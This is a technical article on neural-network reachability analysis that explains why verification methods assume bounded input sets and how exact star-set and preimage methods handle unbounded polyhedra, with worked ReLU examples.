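# Bounded input sets in neural-network reachability analysis: why they are assumed, and when finite input ranges justify them

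## Neural networks, input polyhedra and what "bounded" means

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove properties of software and hardware. It establishes what a trained network outputs on every input in a given set. An engineer may want a proof that an image classifier assigns the same label when each pixel changes slightly, or that a collision-avoidance controller never issues a dangerous command over some range of approach angles. Testing cannot supply that proof, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. The field has common file formats and a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones.

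Most verification methods assume that the input set is bounded, meaning that all its inputs lie within some finite range. Some methods break down without this assumption, while others never use it. Papers tend to state it in half a line, and their wordings are not all equivalent. The assumption looks harmless because pixel values stop at 255 and real quantities in general seem to have finite ranges.

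### Networks and the question put to them

A feed-forward network computes a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ in layers. Each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, computes the affine map Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, and then applies an activation function to every coordinate. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU has two linear pieces, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that ℝⁿ divides into finitely many regions and f is a single affine map on each. The input s to a neuron's activation function is the neuron's pre-activation, and the interval [l, u] of values that s can take over the input set is its pre-activation range.

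*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey, expresses a property to verify as an implication that if x lies in the input set X, then the output f(x) lies in the permitted set Y. It distinguishes X from the input domain, the larger set of all inputs the network can receive. Tools usually look for a counterexample to the implication. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) defines a query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩ of a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, where Q typically describes bad behaviour. If some input satisfies P and its output satisfies Q, the query is satisfiable and the tool returns that input. If no such input exists, the network is safe for all inputs that satisfy P.

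One way to answer this is set propagation, which passes the whole input set through the network layer by layer and compares the resulting set with the unsafe outputs. The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network produces from the input set.

Take a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. It clamps x to the interval from 0 to 1. Let the input set be −1 ≤ x ≤ 3. An exact analysis splits this interval wherever a neuron switches between its two pieces, here at 0 and at 1. To the left of 0 the output is 0, between 0 and 1 it is x, and to the right of 1 it is 1. The union of these outputs is [0, 1], which is the reachable set itself. (A further combination of signs, x below 0 and above 1 at once, is empty, so the analysis drops it.)

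Instead of splitting, a relaxed analysis replaces each ReLU with a convex enclosure, a region that contains the function's graph over the neuron's pre-activation range. With the tightest enclosure for each neuron on its own, h₁ may take any value from 1 to 1.5 at x = 1, where its true value is 1, and h₂ may reach 0.5 at x = 0, where its true value is 0. The computed output set is [−0.5, 1.5]. If outputs above 1.2 are unsafe, the exact analysis proves the network safe, but the relaxed analysis is inconclusive because its output set includes values above 1.2 without showing whether the network can produce them.

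Both analyses are sound, meaning that neither declares a violated property satisfied. Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Of the two, only exact analysis is complete. People use relaxed analysis because it takes less computation. Every neuron whose range straddles zero can double the number of pieces, and Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) note in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* that the number of sets in an exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Relaxation also comes in degrees. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) orders three settings of one verification tool by inclusion: the "relaxed" output set contains the "approximate" one, which contains the exact one.

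### Polyhedra, polytopes and star sets

The input set is usually a polyhedron, the set of points x that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. Each row of the system restricts x to a half-space. A polyhedron can be unbounded, meaning that it extends infinitely far in some direction, as a single half-space does. A polytope is a bounded polyhedron.

Polytopes, unlike polyhedra in general, can also be described by their vertices alone. The documentation of OSCAR, a computer-algebra system, cites the fundamental theorem that every polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, so a list of its vertices determines it. An unbounded polyhedron cannot be described by vertices alone, and it may have none, as with the half-space in three dimensions that OSCAR's *Auxiliary functions* gives as an example. Its description also needs directions. The recession cone of a polyhedron is the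 set of directions d in which one can move indefinitely from any point of the set without leaving it. For a non-empty polyhedron Ax ≤ b, this cone is the set of d with Ad ≤ 0, because A(x + td) = Ax + t·Ad stays at or below b for every t ≥ 0 and every starting point x in the polyhedron exactly when no entry of Ad is positive. A non-zero direction in this cone is called a ray.

"Polytope" has two meanings in this literature. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, reserve it for a bounded polyhedron, as above. Liu and colleagues use it for any intersection of half-spaces, bounded or not. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, write that a ReLU network partitions its domain into "polytopic regions" whose union is all of ℝⁿ. Finitely many bounded sets cannot cover ℝⁿ, so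 some of those regions must be unbounded. A reader who meets "let the input be a polytope" therefore has to check which definition the paper uses before concluding that the input set is bounded.

Much recent work on set propagation uses star sets. Antal and colleagues define a star by a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are generator vectors, and a predicate P, which they take to be a polyhedron. The star represents all points c + Vα whose coefficient vector α lies in P. The two operations needed for a ReLU network take little computation on stars. A layer's affine map changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves P unchanged. Intersecting the star with a half-space hᵀx ≤ g adds the inequality (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc to P. To apply ReLU exactly at one neuron, the algorithm splits the star where that neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron's coordinate to zero on the negative part, and leaves the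 other part unchanged. *NNV* (2020), the paper on a verification tool of the same name, attributes the speed advantage of stars over plain polyhedra to these two operations.

A star can be bounded even when its predicate is unbounded. For example, the half-line x ≤ 0 is a star with centre 0, generator 1 and coefficient α ≤ 0. ReLU maps every point of it to 0, so the algorithm sets the generator to 0. The coefficient α still ranges over an unbounded set, but it no longer affects the result. In general, a non-empty star is bounded exactly when its generator matrix V maps every ray of its predicate to zero.

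Other popular shapes are always bounded. A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each range from −1 to 1, and a hyperrectangle, or box, gives every coordinate a finite interval. The ball ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε around a reference image, the standard input set for robustness questions, is bounded for any finite ε. A method that stores its sets in one of these forms therefore assumes they are bounded, whether or not the paper mentions it.

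### Bounded, closed, compact, finite

People conflate four conditions when they say that inputs "are bounded". A set in ℝⁿ is bounded if some box contains it, and closed if it contains every point that its members approach in the limit. It is compact if it is both closed and bounded, and finite if it has finitely many members. Every finite set is compact, but a compact set can be infinite, and a bounded or closed set need not be compact.

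| Set | Bounded | Closed | Compact | Finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8-bit images of 784 pixels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The box [0, 255]⁷⁸⁴ around them | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The half-space x₁ ≥ 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| The interval 0 ≤ x < 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| The 32-bit floating-point numbers, without infinities | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An 8-bit greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has one of 256 values at each of its 784 pixels, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Because this set is finite, a program could in principle verify a network without any geometry by running it on every image, but there are far too many images for this to be practical. Analysts instead use the box, which is the convex hull of the images. This is sound, because a network that is safe on the whole box is safe on every image in it. It is not complete with respect to the images,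 because the box also contains points that no 8-bit file can store, such as an image with a pixel of brightness 127.5, and a counterexample may be one of those points.

Verification queries can specify a half-space as the input set. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, a formal grammar in which a query contains zero or more assertions. No rule requires each input to have a lower and an upper limit. One of the paper's sample queries declares a 28-by-28 input and makes a single assertion about it, that the first entry is at least 0.

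The same grammar allows the strict comparisons < and >, which can produce sets that are not closed. Suppose the input set is 0 ≤ x < 1 and the network is the identity, f(x) = x. The outputs get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so there is no largest output. A solver that treats < as ≤ without warning enlarges the input set. It remains sound, but it may report a violation at x = 1, which the query excluded. Within an exact analysis, the distinction usually makes no difference. Antal and colleagues put x < 0 on one side of the ReLU split and x ≥ 0 on the other, but both pieces of ReLU give 0 at x = 0, so including the boundary on both sides changes nothing. It would matter for the unit step function, which their paper also covers, because that function jumps at its threshold.

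Compactness is the natural condition to assume, because a continuous function on a non-empty compact set always attains a maximum and a minimum. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) frames reachability as computing the image of "a compact non-empty set" under a continuous function, and then works with smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. These functions may have no maximum on a set that is closed but unbounded. On the whole real line, for example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x) approaches 1 but never reaches it. For a ReLU network on a non-empty polyhedron, maximising one output amounts to solving finitely many linear programs (maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities), one for each region that meets the polyhedron. A feasible linear program either attains its maximum or has an objective that grows without limit, so if the polyhedron is unbounded,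 the network's output either attains a maximum or can be made arbitrarily large.

The finite floating-point numbers are bounded, but the bound is so large that it is nearly useless. The largest finite 32-bit float is about 3.4×10^38, and there are 2^32 − 2^24 finite codes, about 4.3 billion. Roy and colleagues let users write queries with types like float32, which they expect to denote the set of 32-bit floats, or real, which denotes ℝ. Their sample query for real declares ten inputs and restricts only one of them, to the interval from 0 to 1, so the input set is unbounded. Replacing real with float32 makes the input set finite, but each of the other nine inputs can still range from about −3.4×10^38 to 3.4×10^38.

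The gain is slight for a relaxed analysis. If the input set of the clamping network above is −M ≤ x ≤ M, with M ≥ 1, the reachable set is [0, 1], but the relaxed analysis with the same neuron-by-neuron enclosures returns [−(M − 1)/2, (M + 1)/2]. For M = 3.4×10^38, its upper bound is about 1.7×10^38, while the true maximum is 1.

### Two tests for boundedness

One easy, standard way to check whether a non-empty polyhedron Ax ≤ b is bounded is to look at its recession cone, the set of all d satisfying Ad ≤ 0. If the cone contains a non-zero d, the polyhedron extends forever along d; otherwise it is bounded.

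Software can check whether the cone is trivial by solving a single linear program. By Stiemke's theorem, the cone is trivial exactly when the columns of A are linearly independent and some vector y with strictly positive entries satisfies yᵀA = 0. To see why these conditions rule out rays, suppose Ad ≤ 0. Then no term in the sum yᵀAd is positive, but the sum is 0, so every term is 0. Since the entries of y are positive, Ad = 0, and since the columns of A are independent, d = 0. According to JuliaReach's *Polyhedra (AbstractPolyhedron)*, a documentation page for a software library that computes with sets, the library first checks that the polyhedron has more constraints than dimensions, because n or fewer half-spaces cannot enclose a non-empty region of ℝⁿ. It solves the linear program only if the polyhedron passes this check.

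For example, consider the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. In the form Ax ≤ b, the rows of A are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). They add up to zero, so y = (1, 1, 1) satisfies the test and the triangle is bounded. Without the last inequality, no positive combination of the two remaining rows equals zero, and the set is unbounded along the ray (1, 1).

The other way to check boundedness is to minimise and maximise each coordinate over the polyhedron, which takes 2n linear programs. The set fits in a box exactly when all 2n optimal values are finite, and those values are then the limits of the box. JuliaReach's *Set Interfaces* lists this method as the "support_function" option of the boundedness check, next to the "stiemke" option. For 784 pixels it takes 1,568 linear programs, whereas one is enough to decide boundedness, but it also gives the actual limits, which a relaxed analysis needs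 anyway. Antal and colleagues compute the pre-activation range of each neuron in the same way, with a minimum and a maximum over the coefficients of the star. A missing input bound may therefore go unnoticed until the middle of the network, when a solver returns infinity for some l or u.

Both procedures need care with empty sets. In the plane, the inequalities x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1 have no common solution, so they describe the empty set, which is bounded. The system Ad ≤ 0 still has the solution (0, 1), because it does not depend on b.

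The intervals 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 3.4×10^38 have the same matrix A and differ only in b, so they have the same recession cone, {0}. Both are therefore bounded, meaning that neither extends infinitely in any direction. Boundedness doesn't determine how large a set is, but the enclosures of a relaxed analysis depend on size at every neuron.

### How papers word the assumption

Rubies-Royo and colleagues ask whether inputs from "a bounded box" can yield an undesirable output. They define the input set as a bounded set in ℝⁿ, then assume it is a box. Their algorithm relies on boundedness in two steps. It first relaxes the network, which requires a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If the result is inconclusive, it cuts the box in half and tries again on each part. An unbounded interval can't be halved, and cutting it at any point leaves at least one part unbounded.

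*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025), a paper about verification results that come with independently checkable proofs, opens its problem statement with a compact domain D in ℝⁿ. The theorem that follows writes the network as a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and does not use compactness. The paper needs finite limits only later, when it encodes each ReLU for an integer-programming solver and has to assume valid bounds l ≤ s ≤ u on the pre-activation s. Even then, D does not have to be closed, because the encoding only needs numbers l and u that hold for the whole domain.

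Zhang and colleagues define polytopes as bounded polyhedra, so boundedness is partly a matter of definition. They add that the input of a neural network is "typically restricted to some bounded input region", and they use an axis-aligned box because that is common practice. Their output set may be any polyhedron, bounded or not. This difference is natural because their method works backwards from outputs to inputs but computes its linear bounds from the input box.

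Some papers do not state the assumption. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* reports that most verifiers take the input condition to be a conjunction of linear constraints, but does not say whether these constraints must bound the input set. Liu and colleagues likewise require only a polytope in their wide sense. Their survey says that for certain methods a polytope "must be bounded", but this applies to output sets, and they attribute it to their implementation rather than to a theoretical limit. These omissions prove little about the tools, since a verifier may accept a half-space as input and then fail on it.

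Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, go further and state that they do not need the assumption. Their first theorem gives the exact output set of a layer of n ReLUs for an input set X. It sorts the points of X by the signs of their coordinates. Points with only positive coordinates pass through unchanged, points with no positive coordinates go to the zero vector, and points with any of the remaining 2ⁿ − 2 sign patterns keep their positive coordinates and have the others set to zero. The output set is the union of the results. After the proof they observe that "there is no restriction imposed on input set". This is true, since the proof uses only the signs of the coordinates, so X need not be bounded, closed or even convex. When they then specialise to unions of polyhedra Ax ≤ b, which a computer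 can handle, they again do not require the polyhedra to be bounded.

The early algorithms for star sets required bounded inputs. In 2025, Antal and colleagues set out to lift this restriction and found that the exact algorithm works on unbounded sets with the same steps, splitting each set at the activation and transforming the parts. Their relaxed algorithm needed new enclosures for each activation function they treated.

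## Exact propagation of unbounded sets, forwards and backwards

A classical theorem about polyhedra explains why the exact star-set algorithm works unchanged on unbounded inputs. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal and Masara, 2023) was the first paper to add this case.

### Points and rays

The Minkowski–Weyl theorem gives every polyhedron a second description. A non-empty set P in ℝⁿ has the form Ax ≤ b exactly when there are finitely many points v₁, …, v_p and finitely many directions d₁, …, d_q such that P consists of all sums

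λ₁v₁ + … + λ_p v_p + γ₁d₁ + … + γ_q d_q,

where no λ or γ is negative and the λs add up to 1. The λ terms range over the convex hull of the points. The γ terms range over the cone generated by the directions, which is the recession cone of P. A polytope needs no directions. The points don't have to be vertices, which matters for sets that have none: the half-plane x₁ ≥ 0 is the origin plus the cone of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

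Each description makes one of the two operations in a ReLU network easy. An affine map x ↦ Wx + b sends each point v to Wv + b and each direction d to Wd, since the bias doesn't affect directions. The result is still described by finitely many points and directions, so it is a polyhedron. Cutting with a half-space adds one row to Ax ≤ b, so the result is also a polyhedron.

An exact analysis alternates these operations, and setting negative coordinates to zero is a linear map on each part. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N sign combinations, so the procedure stops, and the reachable set is a finite union of polyhedra, some of which may be unbounded.

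This argument does not use a bound on the inputs. Exact algorithms sometimes compute pre-activation ranges, but only as a shortcut. If a neuron's range lies entirely on one side of zero, the algorithm can skip the split because one part would be empty. A linear-programming solver can also determine whether a part is empty without computing any range, by checking whether the set contains a point with a positive pre-activation and, separately, one with a negative pre-activation. An implementation that minimises and maximises the pre-activation instead must treat "unbounded" as a valid solver result.

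The argument also applies beyond ReLU. Antal and colleagues allow any activation function with finitely many linear pieces, even one with jumps. They divide the real line into one interval per piece, and the first and last intervals always extend to infinity.

### When the outputs stay bounded

An unbounded input set can still have a bounded reachable set, as in the clamping network example. Let P_i be one of the non-empty pieces of the input set, on which the network equals M_i x + c_i. The image of P_i is a star with generator matrix M_i and predicate P_i, so the image is bounded exactly when M_i d = 0 for every ray d of P_i. Since M_i is linear, we only need to check the finitely many directions that generate the recession cone of P_i.

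There is also a way to compute M_i d without knowing the piece. Start at any input x₀ and move along x₀ + td. The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is w·x₀ + b + t(w·d). For large t, the sign of w·d decides whether the neuron is active, and if w·d = 0 the neuron contributes nothing to the slope in either case. The slope of the first layer's output is therefore ReLU(W₁d), applied to each coordinate. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives the slope of the whole network far out along the ray:

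f⁰(d) = W_L ReLU(… ReLU(W₁d)),

which is the original network with all biases set to zero. Every ray of the input polyhedron eventually stays inside one piece, because there are only finitely many pieces and each is convex. So the reachable set is bounded exactly when f⁰(d) = 0 for every d in the input polyhedron's recession cone.

Testing f⁰ only on the generators of that cone can miss unbounded outputs, because f⁰ is not linear. For example, on the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, the network y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the smaller of its two inputs. The output is 0 at both generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is 1 at (1, 1) and grows without limit in that direction. The piecewise test detects this because (1, 1) is a generator of both pieces, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂.

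The effect of other activation functions on a ray depends on their two outermost slopes. ReLU has slope 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so it sets the negative coordinates of the ray's direction to zero. Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope on the left, so it only shrinks those coordinates. Hard tanh, which clips its input to a fixed interval, is flat at both ends, so a single layer of hard tanh neurons turns every unbounded set into a bounded one.

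### A half-strip with two outputs

Consider the half-strip x₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, which has the vertices (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the single generating ray (1, 0). Let the network have the two outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁). Two neurons give four sign patterns:

| x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − 2x₁ | Inputs in this piece | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ − x₂, 0) |
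| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | triangle (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1) | (0, x₂ − 2x₁) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | triangle (0, 0), (½, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | the point (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the top row, x₁ − x₂ takes every value from 0 upwards, so the outputs form the horizontal half-line from the origin. In the second row, x₂ − 2x₁ takes every value from 0 to 1, so the outputs form the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The other two pieces add no new points, so the reachable set is the union of the half-line and the segment.

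Only the top piece is unbounded. Its matrix M has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and maps the ray (1, 0) to the nonzero vector (1, 0). The bias-free formula gives the same direction because ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

Suppose a program propagates only the vertices of the half-strip. The vertices (0, 0) and (0, 1) are mapped to themselves, so the program returns the vertical segment and omits the half-line. Cutting the input set into its pieces first doesn't help, because the extra vertices (½, 1) and (1, 1) both go to (0, 0), which is also on the segment. If outputs with y₁ ≥ 5 are unsafe, the program declares the network safe, although the input (6, 0) produces (6, 0). This unsound result is worse than the inconclusive answer of a relaxed analysis, because it gives no sign that part of the output set is missing.

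Splitting an unbounded set in an exact analysis can leave both parts unbounded, although Antal and colleagues remark that only one is. Their remark holds when the recession cone consists of a single ray and the neuron's pre-activation changes along it. This is true of the first neuron here, whose pre-activation grows along the ray. A third neuron ReLU(x₂ − ½) would cut the half-strip lengthwise into two unbounded half-strips, because its boundary is parallel to the ray. When the cone has more rays, both parts can be unbounded even if the cut isn't parallel to an edge of the set. For example, the line x₁ = x₂ divides a quadrant into two unbounded wedges.

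### A convex hull that is not closed

Many algorithms save time by merging pieces into one convex set. This works for bounded pieces because the convex hull of finitely many polytopes is a polytope. If some pieces contain rays, the hull may not be closed, in which case it is not a polyhedron.

The convex hull of the L consists of the points (λt, (1 − λ)s) with λ between 0 and 1, where (t, 0) is on the half-line and (0, s) is on the segment. The second coordinate can equal 1 only if λ = 0 and s = 1, and then the first coordinate is 0. The hull therefore contains only (0, 1) on the line y₂ = 1, although it contains every point with y₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ y₂ < 1. It is not closed, because it contains the points (5, 1 − 1/k) for every positive whole number k (with λ = 1/k, t = 5k and s = 1) but not their limit (5, 1).

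Every polyhedron is closed, so no polyhedron equals this hull. The smallest polyhedron containing the hull is its closure, the half-strip y₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1. Collecting the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the direction (1, 0) from the pieces gives the Minkowski–Weyl description of exactly this half-strip.

Taking the closure is sound and adds only boundary points. Taking the convex hull adds far more. Suppose an output is unsafe when y₁ ≥ 5 and y₂ ≥ ½. The network never produces such an output, but every convex enclosure of the L contains some. A bound on the input helps only if it is small. If we add the constraint x₁ ≤ M, for some M ≥ 1, the horizontal arm ends at (M, 0) and the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (M, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle avoids the unsafe region only if M < 10. Otherwise it contains unsafe outputs that the network never produces, as in the unbounded case.

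### Which representations can hold a ray

An exact analysis needs only affine maps and half-space cuts, so implementers can choose a data structure for speed. Some of the fast ones cannot store the directions in which a set is unbounded.

| Representation | Affine map | Half-space cut | Unbounded sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities Ax ≤ b | eliminates variables, unless W is invertible | adds a row | yes |
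| Star set | multiplies centre and generators | adds a row to the predicate | yes |
| Vertex list | maps each vertex | finds the edges that cross | only with added rays |
| Facet–vertex incidence matrix | maps each vertex | compares signs at vertices | only with added rays |
| Face lattice | maps each vertex | compares signs at vertices | only with added rays |
| Zonotope | multiplies centre and generators | usually leaves the class | no |

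*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) defines the input set as all convex combinations of a list of vertices, so the set is bounded. The method maps the vertices through the affine layer and finds which pairs share an edge. Where the two ends of an edge have opposite signs in some coordinate, it adds the point on the edge where that coordinate is zero, and then it applies ReLU to all the points. An unbounded edge has only one end, so this test cannot find its crossings. In the half-strip example, the edge that leaves the vertex (0, 1) along the ray crosses the boundary of the second neuron at (½, 1) and that of the first at (1, 1). To extend the method, one would have to store each unbounded edge as a vertex v and a direction d, and look for a positive t at which a coordinate of v + td is zero.

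People use vertices despite this limitation because working with inequality systems requires slow conversions. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes how the earlier inequality-based method converts to vertices for affine maps and back to inequalities for cuts, with both conversions requiring a lot of computation. Star sets avoid the conversions but need an optimisation to detect each cut. The face lattice stores every face of a polytope (its vertices, edges and so on up to the whole polytope) and records which faces contain which. A tetrahedron, for example, has 14 proper faces: four vertices, six edges and four triangles. An affine map changes only the vertices' coordinates, and a cut requires only the sign of the neuron's pre-activation at each vertex. If both signs occur, the algorithm divides the polytope.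 If no vertex is positive, it places the whole polytope on the negative side.

That last rule fails for an unbounded polyhedron. The first neuron's pre-activation is 0 at one vertex of the half-strip and −1 at the other. Since neither value is positive, the algorithm would set y₁ to 0 everywhere and lose the half-line at this step.

The facet–vertex incidence matrix is simpler but has the same weakness. It has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 wherever the facet contains the vertex. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) read each neuron's lower and upper limits directly from the vertices, which avoids linear programs. This is correct on a polytope, since a linear function takes its extreme values at vertices. On the half-strip it would return the range [−1, 0] for the first neuron, whose true range is [−1, ∞).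 The matrix doesn't even determine an unbounded set when the vertices are known, since the half-strip and the widening region x₁ ≥ 0, −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ have the same two vertices and the same incidence matrix.

A standard repair adds one coordinate, storing a vertex v as (v, 1) and a direction d as (d, 0). A neuron with weights w and bias b then has the value w·v + b at the vertex and w·d at the direction, and the sign rules work again if they account for both kinds of entry. For the first neuron of the example, the three values are 0, −1 and 1, and the positive one reveals the split. A polyhedron that contains a whole line, such as a half-plane, has no vertices to store. Cutting it along the coordinate axes beforehand solves this, because every non-empty polyhedron inside a single orthant has a vertex.

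Zonotopes cannot be repaired this way without changing their definition, which keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1. Letting one coefficient range from 0 to infinity would add a ray, but the result would be a star set, not a zonotope.

Inequality systems and star sets can represent unbounded sets without modification. Liu and colleagues note that ExactReach, their name for the method of Xiang and colleagues, can use either. The half-strip can be written as a star with centre 0, the identity matrix as V, and the half-strip itself as the predicate. The first affine layer replaces V with the matrix whose rows are (1, −1) and (−2, 1). The split at the first neuron adds α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 to one copy of the predicate and the opposite inequality to the other. The algorithm never lists vertices, so it can't omit a ray.

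### From outputs back to inputs

That star's coefficients, α₁ and α₂, remain the original inputs through every layer, so the predicate of each final star describes the piece P_i it came from. Adding the unsafe output conditions to that predicate gives all unsafe inputs in the piece. Antal and colleagues apply this to a thermostat controller that should switch its heater off between 22 and 23 degrees. They construct the complete set of violating inputs, sample one, and confirm that the network leaves the heater on. The face-lattice method keeps the same information by storing each output polytope with its part of the input set and the affine map between them.

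These methods find unsafe inputs only within the starting set. Finding all of them requires computing the preimage of an output set Y, the set of all x in ℝⁿ with f(x) in Y. Engineers also want preimages, for example, to find the states from which a controller leads to a collision, or to see what a classifier has learned to associate with a label.

Propagating a bounded set backwards can produce an unbounded one. For example, the preimage of [0, 1] under ReLU is the half-line (−∞, 1], because ReLU maps every negative number to 0.

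The condition under which this happens follows from the recession cone. Let Y be a non-empty polytope Cy ≤ e. On the piece P_i, the preimage consists of the points of P_i that also satisfy C(M_i x + c_i) ≤ e. If this set is non-empty, its recession cone contains the directions d of P_i's cone with C(M_i d) ≤ 0. Since Y is bounded, its own recession cone is trivial, so M_i d must be 0. This part of the preimage is therefore unbounded exactly when some ray of P_i lies in the kernel of M_i, the set of vectors that M_i maps to zero. (For an unbounded Y, it is enough that M_i d lies in the recession cone of Y.)

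The image of a piece is bounded if M_i sends every ray of the piece to zero, but even a single ray that M_i sends to zero makes the preimage unbounded.

Many networks satisfy the backward condition automatically. An image classifier with 784 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer has a weight matrix W₁ whose kernel has at least 684 dimensions. Adding any multiple of a kernel vector to an image leaves the output unchanged, so every non-empty preimage in ℝ⁷⁸⁴ contains entire lines.

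### Exact preimages

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute exact preimages over all of ℝⁿ. They describe the result as a rediscovery, because older work had already shown that the preimage of a polyhedron is a union of polyhedra, but few in the field knew of it. Earlier methods assumed a bounded input domain, bounded activation values or surjective activations (ones that take every real value). ReLU meets neither condition on activations, because its values have no upper bound and are never negative.

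Their algorithm works backwards from the output layer by layer. At each layer, it computes the preimage under the activation function and then under the affine map. The preimage of Cy ≤ e under y = Wx + b is CWx ≤ e − Cb, so the affine step takes one matrix multiplication and doesn't require inverting W. Inequality systems are therefore better suited to going backwards than forwards, where a singular W requires eliminating variables.

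One of their examples begins with the map y = −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 and the output interval [2, 3]. The preimage is an infinite band in the plane, 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1. They then compute the preimage of that band under a layer of two ReLUs, one quadrant at a time:

- Where both inputs are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and the preimage is the part of the band in that quadrant. It extends to infinity along (0.32, 0.46).
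- Where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ is positive, ReLU replaces x₁ with 0. The condition becomes 0.32x₂ ≤ 1, or x₂ ≤ 3.125, and x₁ can be any non-positive number.
- Where x₁ is positive and x₂ ≤ 0, the condition would require −0.46x₁ ≥ 0, so there are no solutions.
- Where neither input is positive, ReLU returns (0, 0), which lies in the band. The entire quadrant belongs to the preimage.

All three non-empty parts are unbounded, but the preimage of a non-empty polytope can also be bounded. For example, ReLU(x) lies in [1, 2] exactly when x does. This interval excludes 0, so its preimage contains no points from x ≤ 0, the only piece on which ReLU is constant along a ray. Forets and Schilling's claim that the preimage of a non-empty polytope is a union of unbounded polyhedra, which generalises from unbounded cases, is therefore too strong.

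The method's main limitation is the number of polyhedra it can produce. For a network with k layers of n neurons each and an activation function with b linear pieces, the preimage can consist of on the order of b^(kn) polyhedra, the same growth as in forward analysis. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego et al., 2025) attributes the poor scaling of provable preimage methods to #P-hardness, meaning that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Methods for larger networks therefore approximate the preimage, and the approximations reintroduce the bounded domain.

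### Approximate preimages and the bounded domain

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that encloses a preimage. Kotha, Brix and colleagues assume a bounded input domain X and define the preimage as the set of inputs in X whose outputs satisfy given linear constraints. For a chosen direction c, they compute a lower bound on c·x over the preimage, which gives a half-space that contains it. The half-spaces for several directions intersect in a polyhedron that also contains the preimage.

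Bounding a preimage with half-spaces would also work if the preimage were unbounded. For the half-line x ≤ 1, the search returns the limit 1 in one direction and, correctly, no limit in the other. However, the paper describes the convex hull of the preimage as the intersection of all half-spaces that contain it, and the bounded domain makes this exact. The description holds when the preimage is compact, but for a set like the L above, the intersection is the closure of the hull.

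INVPROP requires the domain because of how it computes lower bounds. Finding the exact minimum requires an integer program, so INVPROP instead relaxes each ReLU and optimises the dual of the resulting linear program. The relaxation requires finite limits l and u on each ReLU's pre-activation, which standard verifiers derive by propagating the input set forwards. This works well in a robustness problem, because the input set is a small ball around one image. In a preimage problem, all that is known about the inputs in advance is that they belong to the domain X. Kotha and colleagues call the resulting bounds "almost vacuous" because, although valid, they must hold for every input in X and so exclude hardly anything.

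The linear relaxations exclude little for the clamping network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). If X is [−100, 100], the inputs that give y ≥ 0.9 are exactly 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 100. With l = −100 and u = 100, the relaxation allows the first neuron's output to be as large as (x + 100)/2. When x is below 1, the second neuron's output can be 0, so the linear program excludes only inputs with (x + 100)/2 < 0.9 and returns −98.2 ≤ x ≤ 100.

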